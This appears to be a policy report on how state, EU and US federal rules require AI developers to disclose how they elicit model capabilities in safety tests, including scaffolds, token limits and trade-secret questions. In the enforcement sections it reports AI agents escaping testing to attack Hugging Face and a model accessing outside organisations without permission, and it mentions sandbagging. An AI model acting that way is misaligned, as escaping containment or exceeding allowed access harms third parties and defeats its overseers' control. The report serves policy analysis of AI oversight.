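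A developer may not have to issue a new report when it improves a model's scaffold. The reporting duty applies when the developer substantially modifies the model, and the developer's own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial. If a company released a coding agent that doubled what an existing model could do on long tasks, it could argue that the model itself had not changed.

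SB 53 requires no public report for models that a company uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer decides what the summaries contain, so the state may learn no more about elicitation from them than the public learns from a system card.

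### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Other laws determine whether a scaffold or a fine-tuning recipe counts as a trade secret.

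These duties apply only to information that the developer wrote into the document and then removed. A company that redacts its token limit must explain the redaction and keep the figure, but it has neither duty if it never mentions the limit. Since the law requires so little about testing, a cautious company will usually find it easier to omit the details than to redact them.

SB 53's clause on false statements may be more useful. It bans every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks its models pose, or about what it does to control them. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

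SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the closest the law comes to penalising a developer for hiding poor elicitation. In the earlier example, the developer's model solved 5% of the hacking tasks. Its testers knew that a larger token budget had raised the number of solved tasks in a sample from one to four, and they had dropped a scaffold that did much better in practice runs. If the company published only its conclusion that the model posed little threat to real networks, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The company would then have to show that the statement was reasonable as well as sincere, which would be difficult when its own data was evidence against it.

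Someone still has to discover the data. SB 53 helps by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. A tester who knew about the dropped scaffold might qualify.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to the large ones. The law firm Davis Polk points out the same gap in New York's law.

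### How New York lost its record-keeping rule

New York began with a more demanding bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March. It would have required developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party with access to unredacted material, and to keep detailed records of their tests. Lawmakers dropped the audit but kept the record-keeping requirement when they passed the RAISE Act in June.

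The passed text of the RAISE Act, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to record which specific tests it used to assess a frontier model and what the results were. The records had to contain "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and the developer had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

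Repeating a test requires knowing the prompts, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the token limit, so this clause would have covered most of the settings that STREAM covers. But developers had to keep the records only "as and when reasonably possible", and they didn't have to publish them. The attorney general could demand to see the company's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them, but had no similar right to see the test records. Outsiders had no right to see the records either, even though the clause required enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The clause would have been most useful in an investigation, when the state could have asked for records that the company was required to keep.

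The public might have learned more from the safety protocol, which the developer had to publish with appropriate redactions. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, running it with more computational resources or combining it with other software. These correspond roughly to what testers call fine-tuning, a larger inference budget and a better scaffold. The act would therefore have required developers to explain, at least as a general procedure, how they tested for gains from better elicitation.

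The 2025 text also prohibited knowing "omissions" and false statements in the required documents. A prosecutor could have used the word "omissions" against a developer that deliberately left out its best scaffold. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers pass agreed amendments. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amending bill on 6 January and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the entire 2025 text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text has no record-keeping rule for tests, no right for the attorney general to see an unredacted protocol and no mention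 of omissions. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level.

The 2025 text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after that date, so on a literal reading the record-keeping rule may have been in force for about a week. Either way, the rule will have no practical effect, because the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027 and the new text applies from then.

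### "In detail", and the power to make rules

The amended RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the duty to publish summaries in a transparency report, the grounds for redaction and the good-faith exception. The table shows the main differences.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework does | "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject |
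| Disclosure that matches best practice | Encouraged but not required | No such clause |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add reporting requirements | None in the act | Yes |
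| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Lawyers have paid little attention to the first difference. Wiley Rein writes that New York uses the same language as California for the framework, and Davis Polk uses both phrasings in its summary without commenting on the change. But a court could reasonably assume that lawmakers who copied a sentence and then altered it wanted the alteration to matter. "Handles in detail" suggests an account of what the company does, whereas "approaches" could mean little more than its intentions.

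The phrase would probably have only a modest effect, because it applies to the framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, and not to the report on each one. It might require a developer to state which elicitation techniques it normally uses, how it sets token limits and when it stops trying to raise a score. But the public still couldn't tell what the testers did with a particular model, because New York, like California, requires only summaries of that.

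New York could require more disclosure through regulation. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. A rule requiring large developers to file their token limits, attempt counts and scaffolds with each set of results would fit this wording.

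A developer might object that lawmakers repealed the record-keeping rule and an agency can't bring it back. The office could answer that the same amendment gave it the power to add requirements, and that a short list of settings is much less than a record complete enough for replication. The office's case seems stronger, but "may consider" is a loose way to grant power, and nobody has tested it in court.

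The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), also needs staff and time. It got its first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which suggests she takes a broad view of what the state may demand. On 10 November DIGIT opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules on testing. Davis Polk notes that rules must go through public notice and comment, so developers are unlikely to face a testing rule when the law takes effect.

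Some lawmakers don't want to wait for the office. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill at the end of October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies can't outmaneuver them. An examiner who could question the testers might discover a poor scaffold even if the company published nothing about it. The bill's effect on elicitation would depend on what the examiners could access and how much time they had.

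### The elicitation items under each law

The next table shows how the laws apply to the ten items of a full disclosure. "Arguably" means that a regulator could make a reasonable case from the wording, but no court has ruled on it. The last column covers records that a developer would have kept privately under the repealed text.

| Item | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Records under the 2025 text |
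|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Arguably required | Arguably required | Required |
| Prompts | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Sampling and attempts | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Required |
| Scaffold and tools | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Required |
| Inference budget | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Required |
| Evaluation fine-tuning | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Required |
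| Staff time | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Checks on failed runs | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Arguably required |
| Dropped approaches | Not required | Not required | Probably not required |
| Rule for stopping | Not required | Arguably, as general policy | Arguably required |

Both laws arguably require a company to disclose which version of the model it tested, because they require a summary of the risks "from the frontier model" being deployed. If the company tested an earlier version, or tested the model only with its filters on, a summary that left this out would describe the risks of something other than that model. The New York entries marked "general policy" depend on the words "in detail". These policies belong in a framework because a company can set them before it sees a model, whereas it can't know in advance how many hours its staff will spend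 testing or which scaffold they will abandon.

Even the 2025 text would probably not have covered approaches that a developer dropped, because it applied only to the tests the developer "used" in its assessment. A company could have kept complete records of the scaffold that scored 5% without recording the better one.

The ban on misleading statements could affect any row. A 2% success rate published as reassurance is misleading if the company omits that it counted single attempts and its own logs show a 64% chance of success within 50 attempts. The ban gives developers a reason to disclose anything that would embarrass them if it came out later, but each developer decides for itself what that includes, before anyone outside has seen the logs.

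### Which models the laws cover

Both states set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, which doesn't directly measure what a model can do. If developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more of the highly capable models.

Both statutes count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then improves it with another 4 × 10²⁵ and sells the result under a new name. The new model is covered because the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶. An equally capable model that the company trained from scratch with 7 × 10²⁵ operations would not be covered.

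Neither statute specifies whether to count failed runs or the computing power that a larger model used to generate training data. The 2025 RAISE Act partly addressed this by covering models that a developer trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed that provision.

A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and Chip Dispatch names Anthropic and OpenAI among those that must register in New York. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to the risk from "its frontier models". Anthropic publishes long system cards for its Claude models, but SB 53 would not require a card for any model below the threshold, and a misleading claim in that card might have to be challenged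 under another law.

The revenue test excludes a different group of companies. A company could raise billions of dollars, train a very capable model and use it internally for years without earning $500 million. It would not have to provide a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. New York's new bill would instead cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. That would include well-funded companies without products, though it would not by itself change the computing threshold.

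By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The Legislature would have to act for any change to take effect. New York's office can recommend changes in its own annual reports, which start in 2028.

### Enforcement so far

The first large state case against an AI developer over catastrophic-risk concerns arose from an accident during testing, and its legal basis is older than SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance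 with state law more broadly.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still make an argument based on SB 53, because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

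*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage generally has to exceed $1 billion. An incident also counts if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, but that is much harder to establish. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

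The case is about containing models, not about how well a company elicits their capabilities, but it shows how little a regulator may get by asking for information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports the claim that the company withheld details of the full set of incidents. These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, a state that wanted the prompts and logs behind a disputed 5% score could expect a long fight. Under SB 53, it also couldn't be sure that the company had kept those records, which the repealed New York rule would have required.

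The penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million. An attorney general can seek fines for several violations, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but a company is unlikely to improve its testing just to avoid the fine.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. DIGIT will be able to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, which could partly make up for the states' limited staff. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Sharing a thin summary more widely won't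 make it more informative, but a state that received summaries from several companies could at least compare them.

### Federal preemption

The federal government could still override both laws. About a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which Davis Polk describes as an attempt to check the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, including by suing states. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so Congress would have to pass a law that displaces the statute, or a court would have to strike it down. In November 2026, Snyder still cited the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to do more.

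SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states can also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, although Davis Polk noted in its account of the final RAISE Act that no such rule existed. This option doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports. If Congress required developers to report on testing without overriding the states, a developer would have to comply with the federal rules and both states' rules.

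## What do EU rules and US federal proposals require developers to tell regulators?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell a regulator how they elicited a model's capabilities in safety tests, while the public gets at most a summary. No US federal law requires anything similar. President Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report the results of safety tests lasted less than 15 months. The main bill now before Congress would give auditors and officials access to test records, but it doesn't specify what developers must record about elicitation.

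### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act doesn't define how detailed the description must be.

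The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months and finished in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks and a statement from its drafters, who say they expected that part to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways, though the Commission has warned those that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

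Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the full Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers dangerous capability tests. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the first list of signatories.

### What the Code demands of the tests

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. It lists the main ways to do this: fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and the way people will use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold. A company that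 sells a hacking or coding agent therefore couldn't rely on a 5% score that the model got with a much plainer scaffold.

The appendix doesn't specify a token limit, number of attempts or hours of work. But the chapter's rules against theft of a model's weights require companies to plan for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The AI Office could reasonably judge elicitation efforts against the same group, since thieves who got the weights could fine-tune the model. The running example's two engineers working for ten days would have far fewer resources than that group.

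Appendix 3.4 is more specific about resources. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. They also need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had about 15 business days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. This suggests that a commercial launch may not allow as much time as the Code calls for, but it doesn't show a breach, because the 20 days are an example and other teams also tested the model.

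Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, with the same standard of access and time. A company can skip external testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip this testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The company has to show this partly with benchmark scores no higher than the older model's, so poor elicitation could help a model qualify.

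### What goes into the report to the AI Office

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the EU market. This report is separate from the system card that a company publishes. Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to describe how it ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model.

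The next table applies these provisions to the ten items of a full disclosure.

| Item | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Required, with a comparison of scores across versions |
| Prompts, scaffold and tools, inference budget, evaluation fine-tuning | Required as part of how the company elicited the model, but with no set level of detail |
| Sampling and attempts | Required as part of how the company ran and scored the tests |
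| Staff time | Required in some form, because the company must describe the resources it gave its testers |
| Checks on failed runs | Arguably required |
| Dropped approaches | Arguably required, if the results affect the picture of the risk |
| Rule for stopping | Not mentioned |

The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any transcript that materially affected its view of the risk. In the running example, 41 of the 100 runs reached the token limit and six failed because of software faults. Five randomly chosen runs would have a 93% chance of including at least one that reached the limit, but only a 27% chance of including at least one with a software fault. A sample this small is likely to miss rare problems, so the AI Office can ask for a larger one.

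The abandoned scaffold is a harder case. It did better in practice runs, but the developer could argue that those runs were preparation and not an evaluation. However, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and to hand over that information on request, so an official who asked why the team chose its scaffold should get an answer. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

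A signatory has to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. Until then, it only has to provide an interim version with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and any major changes to the wider risk. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the company elicited the model's capabilities.

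The EU's rules on updates are stronger than California's, which may not require a new report when a company improves only the scaffold. Under Measure 7.6, a company can have to update its report because of new tools, a larger inference budget or better test methods, if these seriously undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. An outsider nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by changing the scaffold. If that happened on a dangerous capability test, the developer would probably have to revise its report. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one is about to replace it, or it counts as similarly safe.

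The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections. The measure does not require the summary to mention elicitation. Some companies publish more than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company reports with Appendix 3.2, notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in some weapons tests.

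### Industry objections to the drafts

Companies objected most to compulsory outside testing and to the risk of exposing trade secrets. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the third draft still included burdensome external risk assessments and that its transparency and copyright duties threatened trade secrets. Google raised the same concern about trade secrets in July, when it announced it would sign.

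The drafters kept external testing but included the two exceptions. Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. The drafters protected trade secrets mainly by giving the regulator the full report and the public a summary with commercial details removed. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators, which would have measured whether a company was meeting its commitments, and made the reporting duties more precise instead. This makes the Code easier to apply to new kinds of models, but the AI Office must decide case by case whether a paragraph about "scaffolding and fine-tuning" adequately describes elicitation.

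### Confidentiality and enforcement

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code applies these protections to everything that signatories send to the AI Office, so a company can't easily justify withholding a fine-tuning recipe from the regulator just because it would be useful to competitors.

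The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. The AI Office could therefore rerun the 100 hacking tasks with a larger token budget, although its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

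The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to an information request as well as for breaking the main rules, so the AI Office can punish the kind of omission that New York's lawmakers removed from the scope of the RAISE Act.

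The first requests for information went out within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Cornelißen (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

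In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that several of the duties apply only if a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during testing.

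The Hugging Face case also showed that regulators may know little unless companies actively report to them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. A tester could use this channel to disclose that a company had left a better scaffold out of its report.

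### Biden's reporting order

The US government briefly required companies to report test results under Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws or dangerous abilities, and the steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons and on finding and exploiting software flaws. The order did not specifically require developers to report prompts, scaffolds or budgets.

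In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a covered model or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have written questions for them to answer within 30 days, and could have asked how testers elicited the model's capabilities. The answers would have stayed largely within government, since the Defense Production Act restricts the publication of confidential business information.

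President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models itself and could demand their code, training data and weights. This would make the government less dependent on developers' own elicitation, but Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

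### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Size | Main duty on testing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report for each new model | The public; the Commerce Department also gets any redacted parts |
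| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework | The public and officials get a redacted report |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | The Commerce Department gets the full report; the public gets a redacted one |

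The bill's transparency report would have to include information about each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. A later clause calls this information "summaries", which is all SB 53 requires, so the bill may not demand more than SB 53. Neither requirement mentions elicitation. The bill would also forbid a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" on any subject the report has to cover. A company that published the 5% score and deliberately hid the better scaffold would risk violating this rule, unless it could show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

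Developers could redact trade secrets from the public version, but they would have to send Commerce an unredacted copy. California only requires developers to keep the text they redact. Neither rule covers details that developers never wrote into the report. The bill is inconsistent about the yearly audits, because one clause gives Commerce a redacted audit report while the general rule on redactions would entitle it to the full text.

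Of the bill's measures, verification is the most likely to expose poor elicitation. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe their methods and any limits on their access. Commerce could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and could see the supporting material on request. All of this would be exempt from federal freedom of information requests. But verifiers would judge the company's whole system for managing risk, and could do so without questioning the token limit on a hacking test. Commerce could close this gap by using its power under the bill to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, and to set the format of company reports.

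The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong. That would probably rule out New York's proposal for state-licensed examiners. The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

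### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that the draft reflected its policy proposals (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test companies' models. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

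In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

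The draft bill would require evaluators who find an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A weakness of this rule is that poor elicitation, such as a bad scaffold or a small token budget, could lead an evaluator to miss such a risk and have nothing to report.

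## Are agent scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes protectable trade secrets?

Unpublished scaffold code and fine-tuning recipes can probably qualify as trade secrets in the United States and the EU. Token limits, attempt counts and staff hours probably can't, because competitors would gain little from learning them. No court appears to have ruled on any of these items, so the best guidance comes from disputes over medical chatbots, training data, parole scores, pesticides and cigarettes. Governments can force companies to disclose some trade secrets, most easily when the information goes only to a regulator.

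### The legal test

The main US federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects information only if a company has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. California's law is similar, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) explains. The RAISE bill that the New York State Senate considered in March 2025 used a definition close to the federal one. It covered methods, techniques and code, but excluded anything that competitors could readily find out "by proper means". Proper means include inventing the same thing independently and taking apart a lawfully obtained product.

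The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret by the same three elements of secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to protect it. The Directive doesn't override EU or national laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities. A developer in the EU therefore can't avoid a disclosure duty just by showing that its scaffold is a trade secret.

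In the US, a company that claims a trade secret has to prove that it has one. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out a $40 million verdict. The trial judge had wrongly made the accused company prove that others could readily find out the information. The Ninth Circuit also requires the owner to identify the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

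A developer can meet the secrecy and protection conditions for most elicitation details by keeping them out of its publications, limiting access to the staff who need them, and having outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. Most disputes would therefore be about economic value.

### Which details a competitor could use

Scaffold code has one of the strongest claims to trade secret protection. A change of scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, so a competitor that copied a good scaffold could gain a lot without paying to develop it. The developer would still have to say what was special about its own code, because public papers already describe the usual features, such as note-keeping and retries. But an unusual combination of familiar features can be a trade secret if competitors don't know it.

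Fine-tuning data and methods have a similarly strong claim to protection. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning is cheap compared with the original training, so a competitor could use a stolen recipe at little cost. Examples that teach a model to carry out hacking tasks might also help a company build a commercial security product. The amount of data is much less useful to a competitor, who could know that the testers used 2,000 examples and 60 hours on one chip without knowing what the examples contained.

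A prompt's claim to trade secret protection depends on its content. A long prompt that a team refined over hundreds of experiments could save a competitor some work, although it might suit only one model. An instruction to plan ahead and check answers has little value, because anyone can find that advice in public papers. Tool lists usually have an even weaker claim, because most experts would expect a hacking test to include a command line and a network scanner. The design of a custom tool, however, could be a trade secret, as other code can.

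Attempt counts and inference budgets describe how long a test ran. A competitor that learns a test's limit was 50 million tokens can't build anything with that number. If the model is on sale, the competitor can also run its own tests at various limits. The developer has a stronger case for secrecy when the model is unreleased, because a curve of scores against tokens could show competitors how efficient the next product will be. That argument applies much more to the scores than to the token limit.

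Staff hours are the weakest candidate for trade secret protection, and a developer might have to reveal them to protect another secret, such as a scaffold. Courts consider how much a company spent on developing a secret, so a developer that claims a scaffold was expensive to build will need evidence of the work.

A list of approaches the testers dropped is harder to judge. US trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, because such knowledge saves a competitor from repeating expensive failures. A detailed log of failed scaffolds might qualify, but a statement that the testers tried eight scaffolds and dropped seven probably wouldn't.

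### Scaffolds for testing and scaffolds for sale

A scaffold used only for testing is easy to keep secret because customers never touch it. But the developer may struggle to show that the scaffold has economic value, since it brings in no revenue directly. The developer could argue that the scaffold saves money in research or helps the company find weaknesses before its competitors do. Its case would be stronger if the scaffold shared code with a commercial agent.

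Scaffolds in commercial products have obvious value but are harder to keep secret, because customers can watch them work and some developers publish the code. OpenAI has released the source code of its Codex command-line tool, so it can't claim that code as a secret, but it could still claim private modifications it made for a test. The three scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared were all open source, so a developer that used one of them unchanged couldn't claim it as a secret.

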